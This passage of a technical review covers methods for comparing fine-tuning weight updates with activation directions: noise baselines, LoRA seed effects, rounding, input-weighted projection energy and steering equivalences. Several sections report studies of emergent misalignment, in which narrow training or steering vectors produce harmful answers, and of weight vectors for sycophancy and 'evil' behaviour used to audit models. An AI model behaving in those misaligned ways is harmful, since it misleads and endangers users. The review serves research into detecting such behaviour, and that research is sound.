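To find out whether the article or the questions produced this pattern, Pulici and colleagues trained another set of LoRAs, each on the text of one article and the questions for another. The distances correlated with the text (0.22) but hardly at all with the questions (0.03). This is to be expected, because the training objective covered every token and most of the tokens belonged to the article.

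Similar updates did not turn out to be useful substitutes for one another. For each of 30 articles, the researchers searched a bank of 120 LoRAs trained on other articles and picked the one with the closest weights. It came from the right domain in 26 cases. They then measured recall of the article's facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences:

| LoRA applied | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.422 |
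| Random LoRA from the bank | 0.415 |
| LoRA with the closest weights | 0.435 |
| The article's own LoRA | 0.507 |

The closest LoRA beat a random one by 0.020, but this difference was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.038 to 0.075). The article's own LoRA beat a random one by 0.091, so the interval allows for a benefit up to about four fifths as large. The test had limited power. With 30 articles and three facts each, even the article's own LoRA was not distinguishable from using no LoRA. The experiment leaves open whether similar updates hold similar knowledge, but it shows that clear grouping by subject is not enough to establish that they do.

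In the first version of the study, a default setting cut the training texts short, so that for 44% of articles no training example kept any of its answer. Correcting this error reversed a comparison between LoRAs trained with and without the article, but changed the correlations between weights and meaning by at most 0.021. The pattern of distances had therefore shown almost no sign of an error that had a large effect on behaviour.

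### Directions common to unrelated training

Full fine-tuning has no A matrix and no rank limit, yet updates from unrelated datasets still overlap. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. For each pair of runs, Altaf computed the subspace overlap of the top 16 u vectors and the signed cosine of the whole updates.

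| Runs compared | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text, different seed and sample | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.003 to 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia and the same articles shuffled | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
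| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – |

On Qwen, training on instructions and training on code gave an overlap of 0.20, five times chance. Instructions and scrambled text gave nearly the same overlap, so the 0.20 doesn't show that the instruction and code datasets taught the model something in common. The signed cosines for unrelated data were close to zero. The updates wrote along some of the same directions, but with different signs or strengths, or in response to different inputs. Altaf attributes the overlap to directions that fine-tuning uses in general.

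One such direction may control how often the model produces common words. Altaf took the strongest u vector of each MLP-down update in Qwen and calculated how much more likely it made each token. In the last third of the layers, the average correlation between this effect and how common the token was in the training data was 0.33 for shuffled words, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Random directions exceeded about 0.19 only 5% of the time. The pattern varied between layers, and Altaf did not correct for testing many of them, so this is a candidate explanation at most.

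The same problem affects comparisons with activation directions. Suppose an update from safety training has five times the chance level of projection energy along a refusal direction. If an update from training on Wikipedia articles has just as much, the energy is not specific to safety training. Drake and Eberstadt's definition of recruitment therefore requires a control run.

No control matches the original run in every respect. Altaf gave each dataset the same number of training tokens, but Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps and the instruction runs about 1,850. Matching the number of steps instead required at least 2.5 times as many code tokens. On Qwen, the longer code run overlapped with the first code run by only 0.37, although it included 97% of the first run's examples. The amount of training can therefore change an update's directions considerably.

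### Swapping half the preference labels

A stricter control keeps the training texts and removes only what the model is supposed to learn from them. Altaf did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the response labelled as better in each pair. Two ordinary DPO runs used different seeds and different samples of 10,000 pairs. The control used the same pairs as the first run but swapped the labels in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn.

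The labels made a clear difference to behaviour. On about 190 unseen pairs, the ordinary runs preferred the better response 65% and 74% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. The weights gave a mixed picture:

| Runs compared | Subspace overlap | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two ordinary runs | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| First ordinary run and control | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
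| Second ordinary run and control | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

The first run's subspace overlap with a run that had learned the preferences was almost the same as its overlap with one that had not. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses its effect on the update, but subspace overlap ignores sign, so it does not reflect this reversal. The signed cosine, which keeps the sign, did distinguish the two runs.

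It is less clear how much of the 0.084 comes from learning preferences. The two ordinary runs shared 16% of their pairs, and identical examples tend to push both updates the same way. The second run and the control also shared 16%, but about half of those pairs had swapped labels, so their effects would partly cancel. The shared examples alone could therefore produce a difference in cosine. But the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen shared only 1% of their examples and still had a cosine of 0.080. Settling the question would take disjoint samples and several control runs, and this experiment had one control run on one model.

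### How many directions does an update use?

An update's rank can help determine how many directions to keep, but Altaf found that different measures of rank give very different values for the same update. The table shows these values for the instruction-trained Qwen model as a fraction of the maximum possible rank, averaged over matrices. For comparison, it includes the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise.

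| Measure | Definition | Update | Noise | Gap below noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the strengths, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | The effective rank defined earlier | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% |
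| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones. Measures that count directions mostly reflect the tail, while stable rank depends mostly on the few strong ones, so the update can accurately be called both "nearly full rank" and "highly concentrated".

The cutoff for how many directions to keep changes the overlap expected by chance. For a square matrix with the average values in the table, keeping 90% of the energy would give a chance overlap of 0.54 with any smaller subspace, while using the stable rank as the cutoff would give about 0.10.

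An update can be concentrated without the model having learned anything specific. The shuffled-words runs had the most concentrated updates, although a model can learn little from scrambled text beyond how often each word occurs. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the energy on average, compared with 8% for instructions. Altaf has no explanation for this.

The difference between two unrelated models' weights can look like a fine-tuning update. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented language model, has a weight cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its base model, so the two do not share an initialisation. Its real parent appears to be a checkpoint the developers published separately, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting the main release gives a difference with a stable rank of 0.077, close to the real update's 0.080 and well below the 0.336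 for noise. Someone who subtracted the wrong base model would therefore get a plausible "update" that mostly reflected two separate pretraining runs.

### Rounding in 16-bit formats

Developers often store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near a weight of 0.02, representable values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than 0.00006. A typical step is smaller than that at a learning rate of 0.00002, which the instruction runs used. In the first runs, Altaf kept the weights in bfloat16 during training, and 77 to 98% of them never changed. In the later runs, the weights were kept in a 32-bit format, and practically all of them changed.

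Rounding also affects released models. In OLMo 2 1B, exactly zero entries make up 39% of the update from the DPO stage and 52% of the update from the reinforcement learning stage that followed. Altaf simulated the rounding errors and found that only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The remaining directions may consist largely of rounding error.

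Including such directions would usually lower the overlap between two updates. Rounding could also raise it, because the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the weight, so small changes to large weights are more likely to be rounded away. Two runs from the same model would therefore tend to lose changes in the same large weights, whatever they learned.

### A ratio that cancels data and seed effects

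You can account for unwanted differences between runs by including the same differences in a baseline, rather than removing them. Kim and colleagues did this with small student models that imitate reasoning models. Each teacher was a blend of two models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers briefly. The mix λ ran from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second). The researchers wanted to know whether changing the teacher altered a student's update more than changing the training examples did.

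They split the training problems into halves a and b and trained a LoRA on each half for each teacher. If a_λ and b_λ are the updates for a given blend and φ is the subspace overlap, their ratio is

R(λ) = [φ(a₀, b_λ) + φ(b₀, a_λ)] / [2φ(a_λ, b_λ)].

Every overlap in the formula compares one half of the data with the other, so differences due to the data or the seed affect the numerator and denominator equally. Only the numerator compares different teachers. If changing the data alone gives an overlap of 0.4, and changing both the data and the teacher gives 0.1, then R is 0.25. An R of 1 means changing the teacher made no further difference.

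As λ increased, the ratio R generally fell most where the teacher stopped reasoning at length, which happened at different blends for the three pairs of teachers. A permutation test across all three pairs gave p = 0.0035 for this association. The teachers' solutions also became shorter at the same points, and R's association with length was stronger (p = 0.0002). R therefore located the change in the updates, but these results don't establish whether reasoning style or length caused it.

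One pair of teachers partly separated the effect of solution length from the effect of reasoning before answering. Solutions shortened by roughly half between λ = 0 and 0.2, while the teacher still reasoned before answering, and by roughly half again between 0.2 and 0.4, when it stopped. Over the first step, the LoRAs kept 50 to 58% of the region that earlier ones had in common, relative to LoRAs that differed only in their data, and over the second they kept 12 to 19%. Length alone does not explain this difference, but it is a single comparison, and Kim and colleagues chose its reference after seeing other results.

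A shared seed could have inflated these figures, since LoRAs with the same seed start from the same A matrix. The researchers repeated the comparison using regions only from LoRAs with other seeds. The shares were 56 to 66% for the first step and 15 to 23% for the second, so the contrast did not depend on a shared initialisation.

A ratio of overlaps can stay steady while both overlaps fall. In one of the nine combinations of teachers and student, the denominator of R, which is the overlap between the two data halves, was 0.38 when λ was 0.2. It had dropped to 0.07 by λ = 0.4, and it was only 0.04 for the teacher that always answered briefly (λ = 1). Because the denominator shrank too, R stayed between 0.62 and 0.74 even though the overlap with the λ = 0 updates had become very small. When the denominator was instead the geometric mean of the data-half overlaps at 0 and at λ, the largest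 drop came where the teacher stopped reasoning in all nine combinations. Reporting the raw overlaps alongside the ratio makes this problem visible.

### Response length and cosines within a training run

Response length also confounded a study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. Response length could also cause a difference in overlap between "safe" and "risky" updates.

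Rao and colleagues also tested whether a cosine computed during training could reveal when misalignment emerges. They took the cosine between v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t), where v(t) is a LoRA vector at step t. Movement in a straight line gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that the LoRA's direction changed sharply around the onset of misalignment.

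The new study found a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment rate did not change at that point. In later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

This is evidence against using sharp turns in training as a sign of misalignment. It is less informative about overlap, because the cosine compares successive movements within a single run and does not involve a second update or an activation direction. The study also used only one model and reported no correlation coefficient.

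### Controls, from cheapest to most expensive

1. Compute the cosine between the weights of the two models before subtracting them. Altaf found values of at least 0.99 for seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. A value near zero means that you probably have the wrong base model. Heavy further training can also lower it, to between 0.20 and 0.60 in the code and maths models that Altaf checked.
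2. Count the entries of the update that are exactly zero. If there are many, use weights stored in a 32-bit format or leave out directions that rounding alone could produce.
3. Compute the chance level for the same number of directions, with matching variance if possible. Choose the cutoff before looking at the scores, and report results for several cutoffs.
4. For LoRAs, record the seeds and compare A with its starting value. Compare the product BA instead of A alone, and use r/d_in as a reference for the cosine between runs with different seeds.
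5. Report the signed cosine of whole updates next to the subspace overlap. For a single activation direction, check which inputs make the update write along it, and with which sign.
6. Repeat the original training with a new seed and a sample that shares no examples with the first. The overlap between the repeats shows how high a score you can expect when two runs learn the same thing.
7. Train on unrelated data with the same format, response length and number of tokens. This gives the overlap, or the projection energy along an activation direction, that fine-tuning produces in general. If you cannot match tokens and optimiser steps together, run one control for each.
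8. Train on the same texts with only the factor under study removed, for example by swapping half the preference labels. Check that the control's behaviour differs as intended, since a control that learned the behaviour anyway is no use as a baseline.
9. Repeat both the original training and the control with several seeds, and base the uncertainty on differences between runs. Layers within one run are not independent repeats, so a narrow confidence interval over layers does not show that a new run would give the same result.

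## Does overlap in the weights match the effect on activations?

An update ΔW changes a matrix's output for an input x by ΔWx. Projection energy depends only on ΔW, not on the inputs the matrix receives when the model runs. An update can therefore have nearly all its weight energy along one output direction and still shift activations mostly along another.

### Weighting an update by its inputs

Let P be the projector onto an interpretable basis in the output space. The part of the shift inside the basis is PΔWx, with squared length xᵀΔWᵀPΔWx. A number equals its own trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and moving x to the end of the product leaves the trace unchanged. Averaging over inputs then gives

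average of ‖PΔWx‖² = tr(PΔWCΔWᵀ),

where C is the inputs' second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. Dividing by the same expression without P gives the input-weighted projection energy:

E_C = tr(PΔWCΔWᵀ) / tr(ΔWCΔWᵀ).

This is the share of the average squared activation shift that lies in the basis. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, C cancels and the share equals the unweighted projection energy. Using the unweighted energy therefore amounts to assuming that inputs are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction.

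Suppose an update has two terms, with strengths 10 and 1, and the inputs have mean squares of 1 and 400 along the corresponding v vectors. Each term contributes its squared strength to the weight energy, and its squared strength times the corresponding mean square to the activation shift.

| Output direction | Strength | Mean square of input | Weight energy | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
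| u₁ | 10 | 1 | 100 (99%) | 100 (20%) |
| u₂ | 1 | 400 | 1 (1%) | 400 (80%) |

If u₂ is the refusal direction, the unweighted projection energy along refusal is 1% and the input-weighted energy is 80%. Most of the activation shift is along refusal, but a reader who saw only the unweighted energy could conclude that fine-tuning hardly affected it.

The weighted version also accounts for correlations between inputs. Suppose the target direction is (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the two inputs have mean zero and correlation ρ. The unweighted energy is 50% for every ρ, while the weighted energy is 0.5 + 0.4ρ, which ranges from 10% to 90%.

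The two versions can differ more when the inputs are more uneven. If the largest eigenvalue of C is κ times the smallest, weighting can change the odds E/(1 − E) by a factor of at most κ. In the table, κ is 400 and the odds for u₂ rise from 1:100 to 4:1, which is the maximum possible change.

You can compute E_C without building C by recording the inputs to the matrix, multiplying each by ΔW, and comparing the squared lengths of the results before and after projection. As with CKA, the result applies only to the kind of text you used.

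### Large, nearly constant inputs

Differences as large as those in the example do occur in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same whatever the text, and they act as bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input.

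A rank-one update can act like a steering vector when vᵀx is nearly constant across inputs. It shifts the output by σ(vᵀx)u, so if vᵀx is always close to 20, it adds roughly 20σu every time. A strength of σ = 0.4 is then enough to add a vector of length about 8.

The second-moment matrix combines this constant effect with the varying one. If μ is the average input and Σ is the covariance matrix, then C = Σ + μμᵀ and

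average of ‖ΔWx‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + tr(ΔWΣΔWᵀ).

In the example, the mean square of 400 could come from an input with mean 19.9 and standard deviation 2, in which case the u₂ term would act almost like a fixed steering vector. It could also come from an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, in which case the term would push activations in both directions and average to zero. E_C is the same in both cases, so it helps to report the constant and varying parts separately.

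Updates of higher rank can also behave like a single steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRAs on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector each LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens of two passages, a training example and a description of the battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks they plotted, nearly all pairs of these vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1. A rank-64 LoRA can write along up to 64 directions, but on these inputs it wrote along about one. Adding a fixed vector extracted from these shifts matched the LoRA at early layers on one task, though it was less reliable and generalised less well.

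Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, but attention can spread their effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that later layers direct much of their attention to these tokens, which contribute nearly the same value vector everywhere. If an update to the value matrix changes the value vector at a token with a massive activation, it could add almost the same vector at many later tokens.

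These few tokens can also distort E_C. Normalisation gives every token's vector a similar length before a block uses the residual stream, but it does not usually rescale the neuron values that enter the MLP-down matrix. Wang, Engels and colleagues left out early tokens because the LoRA's output sometimes spiked on them. Computing E_C with and without such tokens shows whether they determine the result.

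A large constant shift can also have no effect. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) proves this for attention in which image tokens attend only to text tokens. Adding one vector to every text key leaves the output unchanged, because it changes all of an image token's attention scores by the same amount, and equal changes cancel in the softmax. Adding one vector to every text value does change the output, by exactly that vector, because attention weights sum to one. Many language models rotate keys according to position, which makes the cancellation inexact, but the size of a shift in the keys is still a poor guide to its effect.

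The same paper gives the example of an image model trained to draw a fictional person. Fixed steering vectors reproduced the person's coarse look but gave them a different identity, while a LoRA of the same size preserved the identity.

### Which rank-one updates act like steering?

In 2026, *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proved that whether overlap in the weights matches the effect on activations depends on which attention matrix is updated. A rank-one update to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along the same direction for all data, while a rank-one update to the query or key matrix shifts it in a direction that depends on the context.

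The proof is for linear attention, a simplification that omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. The block's output at token i is

W_O W_V Σⱼ (qᵢᵀkⱼ)xⱼ,

where qᵢ is the token's query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Adding a rank-one update uvᵀ to each matrix in turn shows why they differ:

| Matrix updated | Shift at token i | Direction |
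|---|---|---|
| Output | (a number) × u | Fixed |
| Value | (a number) × W_O u | Fixed |
| Query | (vᵀxᵢ) × W_O W_V Σⱼ (uᵀkⱼ)xⱼ | Depends on the context |
| Key | (uᵀqᵢ) × W_O W_V Σⱼ (vᵀxⱼ)xⱼ | Depends on the context |

For query and key updates, the direction comes from a weighted sum of the tokens in the context. If that sum points roughly the same way in most texts, the update will still resemble a steering vector. Whether it does depends on the inputs, so it cannot be determined from ΔW alone.

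In the experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-one shifts, as predicted. Query and key updates produced shifts spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. Adding up weight energy across matrix types could therefore overstate the importance of queries and keys. When all the attention matrices were trainable, applying parts of the update separately showed that queries and keys contributed meaningfully, but their effect and that of values and outputs did not simply add up.

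Parts of the result also hold for ordinary attention. A rank-one output update still shifts the output exactly along u. A value update leaves the attention weights of its own layer unchanged, so with a single head its shift also has a fixed direction. With several heads, u can have a component in each head, and the heads can weight the same tokens differently, so the direction of the combined shift can vary. The effects of query and key updates still depend on context. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this dependence by training adapters on all four attention matrices, so that a fixed update has an effect that varies with the text.

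The theorem also covers only the shift the block itself writes. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so a shift that starts along one direction can spread into others.

### A first-order equivalence

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, make a similar comparison for the MLP block. Most current models use a gated MLP, which computes neuron values

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

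from its input h and outputs W_d m. Here φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_g, W_u and W_d are the gate, up and down matrices.

They compare a small change to the weights with a small change Δh to the input to first order, ignoring products of small changes. Steering changes the neurons' inputs by W_g Δh and W_u Δh. Fine-tuning changes them by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, and these changes pass through the rest of the block in the same way. Fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔW_d)m, the direct effect of changing the down matrix, which has no counterpart in steering. Adding a vector after the MLP can supply this term.

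The equivalence holds for one input at a time. The vector that reproduces a weight update generally differs between inputs, so a fixed steering vector is enough only if the shift is nearly constant. The main method in the paper is therefore an adapter that computes its vector from the current activation:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices and φ can also be the identity. The adapter acts on the residual stream after each block, because MLP outputs made up only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output in a Llama model.

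Adila and colleagues tested this on six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, using four models with one to eight billion parameters. The adapter's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% of the trainable parameters. The conference abstract gives a revised range of 0.4 to 1.5 points. Both abstracts also say that the method consistently beats LoRA, but in the longer paper's detailed results for Qwen 3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter averaged 0.9 below.

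The version most relevant to overlap uses one fixed vector per layer. On average, it scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. With Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, it was 11.8 points behind, compared with 3.1 for the input-dependent adapter. Fixed vectors can therefore come close to full fine-tuning on some tasks but fall well short on others.

Weight updates and activation adapters can also learn the same output directions. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and an adapter together, the shifts they produced had high cosine similarity on 100 sampled prompts. Their analysis explains why this happens early in training. Each gradient is the matrix of current errors multiplied by a matrix of activations, so both updates shift the output along combinations of the same errors.

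The authors note that the equivalence may fail for large updates. They also changed both where they intervened and how many interventions they made, so the experiments don't fully separate the effects of the two. Different internal changes can produce similar accuracy, so these results do not show that the adapter and fine-tuning produce the same activations.

### Scores that depend on coordinates

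Some changes of coordinates leave a model's behaviour exactly the same but change its overlap scores. For example, after normalisation rescales the stream, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If you instead multiply each column of the reading matrix by the corresponding gain and set the gains to 1, the model computes the same function, but the update ΔW becomes ΔWD, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains.

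Suppose an update has a single row (1, 1), the gains are 10 and 1, and a probe reads only the first coordinate. The squared cosine between the update's read direction and the probe is 0.5. Folding in the gains changes the row to (10, 1) and the squared cosine to 0.99. The folded version is the right one to compare with a direction in the residual stream because, apart from the overall rescaling, it acts on the stream itself.

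Rescaling the inputs also changes the unweighted projection energy on the write side. In the earlier example, dividing the second input by 20 reduces its mean square from 400 to 1. To keep the output the same, the strength of the u₂ term must rise from 1 to 20. The weight energies are then 100 and 400, so the u₂ term's share rises from 1% to 80%.

E_C does not change when an invertible matrix M transforms the inputs x into Mx. The update ΔW becomes ΔWM⁻¹ and the second-moment matrix C becomes MCMᵀ, so the factors of M cancel in ΔWCΔWᵀ. This is a strong reason to prefer E_C when inputs are available.

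E_C still depends on how you measure length and angle in the output space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, a difference-of-means steering vector d becomes Ad, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. For example, if d = w = (1, 1) and A stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10, the two vectors become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to about 0.2, although the probe's score for d is still 2.

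Only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling preserve all cosines. Yao and colleagues argue that if a change of parameters alters a score without altering the model's function, the score is a property of the parameters rather than the model. This applies to cosines among queries or keys, because a matching change to the key matrix can cancel many invertible changes to the query matrix. Those changes don't affect cosines in the residual stream. Many models also divide the stream by its root mean square, which depends on ordinary length, so arbitrarily stretching its coordinates would change what the model computes. Ordinary angles are therefore a reasonable default in the stream, but shifts of equal length can still have very different effects.

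### Choosing an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed measuring angles with a causal inner product. This inner product starts from the model's last step, where the probability of a token y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), with λ(x) the final activation and γ(y) the token's output vector. You can transform the γ vectors by an invertible matrix A and the λ vectors by (A⁻¹)ᵀ without changing any probability (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026).

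The causal inner product is a way to choose among these coordinate systems. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a concrete version in which the inner product of a and b is aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b, where γ is the output vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is its covariance matrix.

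An inner product can also convert between steering directions and probes. In the earlier example with a shared fluctuation, the difference of means was (1, 0) and the best probe was (1, −1). If the first coordinate also has a little independent noise, multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse of the combined covariance of the noise and the shared fluctuation gives a multiple of (1, −1). The two directions therefore represent the same concept once the covariance is taken into account. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the causal inner product with unifying probing and steering.

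The choice of inner product can change an overlap score considerably. For example, a shift of (1, 1) has half its squared length along the first coordinate under the standard inner product, but only 10% under one that gives the second coordinate nine times as much weight. The causal inner product comes from the vocabulary at the end of the model, so using it for an update in a middle layer assumes that the later layers preserve that geometry.

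Gradients offer a more direct way to weight directions by their effect. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) score each term of a LoRA by uᵀGv, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update. For a single input a with output gradient g, the score is (uᵀg)(vᵀa), which multiplies how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output along u by how strongly the input activates the term.

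They used these scores to adjust the strengths in trained rank-16 LoRAs while keeping the directions fixed. Changing about 1,000 numbers in an eight-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by up to 4.4 points. Gains varied by task and model, and even random adjustments sometimes improved on the original LoRA. The trained strengths are therefore an imperfect guide to how useful each direction is. Gradient scores are also limited to describing small changes, and they depend on the chosen loss, which may not reflect the behaviour under study.

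### What the amplification factor measures

The LoRA paper's claim that fine-tuning amplifies existing features by a factor of about 20 also rests on norms of weights. Its amplification factor is

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖UᵀWV‖_F,

where U and V contain the update's output and input directions. The denominator measures how strongly the original matrix W already connects those inputs to those outputs. The figures for GPT-3's query matrix were:

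| Quantity | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Norm of W between the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Amplification factor | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| Norm of W between random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Factor for a random update of equal norm (own calculation) | about 340 | about 11 |

A random update would have a much higher factor than the learned one, because W has very little strength between random directions. A high factor is therefore not evidence that an update amplifies something W already does. W is 16 times stronger between the update's directions than between random ones at rank 4, and about 6 times stronger at rank 64, which is better evidence of this.

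The factor also doesn't measure how much larger the activations become. W can produce output along the update's output directions from inputs outside V, and the denominator leaves those inputs out. If the four output directions were random, W's total norm along them would be about 1.1, and the ratio would be about 6 instead of 21.6. Comparing the average of ‖ΔWx‖² with the average of ‖UᵀWx‖² on real inputs would measure the effect on activations.

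### Measuring the activation shift directly

Another approach is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtract their activations at a chosen layer. The difference includes the effects of every updated matrix and nonlinear step before that layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did this for 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code.

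They asked whether the shift on training prompts resembled the shift on unrelated test prompts. They reconstructed each test shift from the average training shift and the top k principal components of the training shifts. With 128 components and activations from the last prompt token, the average cosine between reconstructed and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. For comparison, a vector's projection onto 128 random directions in this 5,120-dimensional stream has a cosine of about 0.16 with the original vector. That baseline is somewhat too low because the reconstruction also includes the average training shift, which would raise the score if all prompts shared a constant shift.

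The resemblance was stronger for test prompts whose original activations lay more within the main directions of the training prompts. At layer 32, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training directions. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. The random directions did not match the activations' variance, so they are a weak control.

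The study did not compare the results with harmless fine-tuning, so the shared shift could partly reflect a change in format or style. It also used only prompt tokens, which leaves out shifts that appear once the model starts to answer. Comparing answer tokens is harder because the two models soon generate different text and therefore have different inputs. Giving both models the same written answer avoids this problem.

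An average shift in activations can also serve as a steering vector. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the shift over 6,000 coding prompts. Adding this vector to the original model at three times its natural size produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. These answers contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. At this scale, the average shift therefore reproduced much of the misalignment but not every effect of fine-tuning.

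As with CKA, it is hard to tell which layer's weights caused a shift, and the measurement cannot reveal a change that none of the prompts activates.

### Building the reference direction in weight space

Contrastive weight steering avoids comparing weights with activations by constructing a reference from weights. Its developers fine-tune one copy of a model on responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another on responses that show the opposite. They generate both sets with suitable instructions, which they remove before training. Subtracting the weights of the second model from those of the first gives

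w = θ₊ − θ₋.

The subtraction is meant to cancel changes that both runs share, such as learning the response format. Adding a multiple of w to a model steers its behaviour. You can audit another fine-tuned model by computing the signed cosine between w and that model's weight update.

In the developers' tests, weight steering often generalised further than activation steering. On sycophancy, for example, it was better at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. The developers also built weight vectors for "evil" behaviour and compared them with the weight updates from training on emergent misalignment datasets and control datasets. With a few exceptions, the cosine between the vectors and the updates distinguished the two groups, and the method did not need a prompt that made the model misbehave.

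The meaning of the reference is less direct than that of an activation direction, because it comes entirely from the two training sets. If the responses in those sets differ in length as well as in the trait, w will include both differences. The developers also warn that a single cosine may be unreliable, and that w may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise. The comparison requires models with the same starting weights, and each new trait takes two more training runs.

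The random seed also affects the cosine. LoRAs with independent A matrices can learn from identical gradients and still have a cosine of only about r/d_in. Changes common to both runs may therefore not cancel in w if the runs use different seeds, and a model that learned the same trait may have a very low cosine with w.

Weighting the cosine by the inputs can reduce this problem:

cos_C(ΔW, ΔW′) = tr(ΔWCΔW′ᵀ) / √(tr(ΔWCΔWᵀ) tr(ΔW′CΔW′ᵀ)).

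The input-weighted cosine compares the activation shifts that two updates cause on the same inputs. In the earlier example of two rank-8 LoRAs with identical gradients but different seeds, the expected cosine between the weights was 0.002. If the gradient has a single output direction u and a single input direction v, both updates shift the output along u with the same sign for any input along v, so the input-weighted cosine on those inputs is 1. On inputs spread evenly over all directions, it is 0.002.

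## Does the overlapping part of an update cause the behaviour?

An overlap score doesn't show whether the overlapping part of an update changed the model's behaviour, even when the score is weighted by real inputs. A projection test checks this by splitting the update into the part inside a chosen subspace and the part outside it, then running the model with each part alone to see which one produces the behaviour.

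### How to run a projection test

Let P = QQᵀ be the projector onto the subspace and I the identity matrix. On the write side, any update splits exactly into

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW.

The two parts are perpendicular, so their energies add up to the energy of ΔW. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the subspace before measuring any behaviour.
2. Split the update to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a matrix that reads from the stream, put the projector on the right instead, which gives ΔWP and ΔW(I − P).
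3. Build four models: the original, the original plus the inside part, the original plus the outside part, and the fully fine-tuned model.
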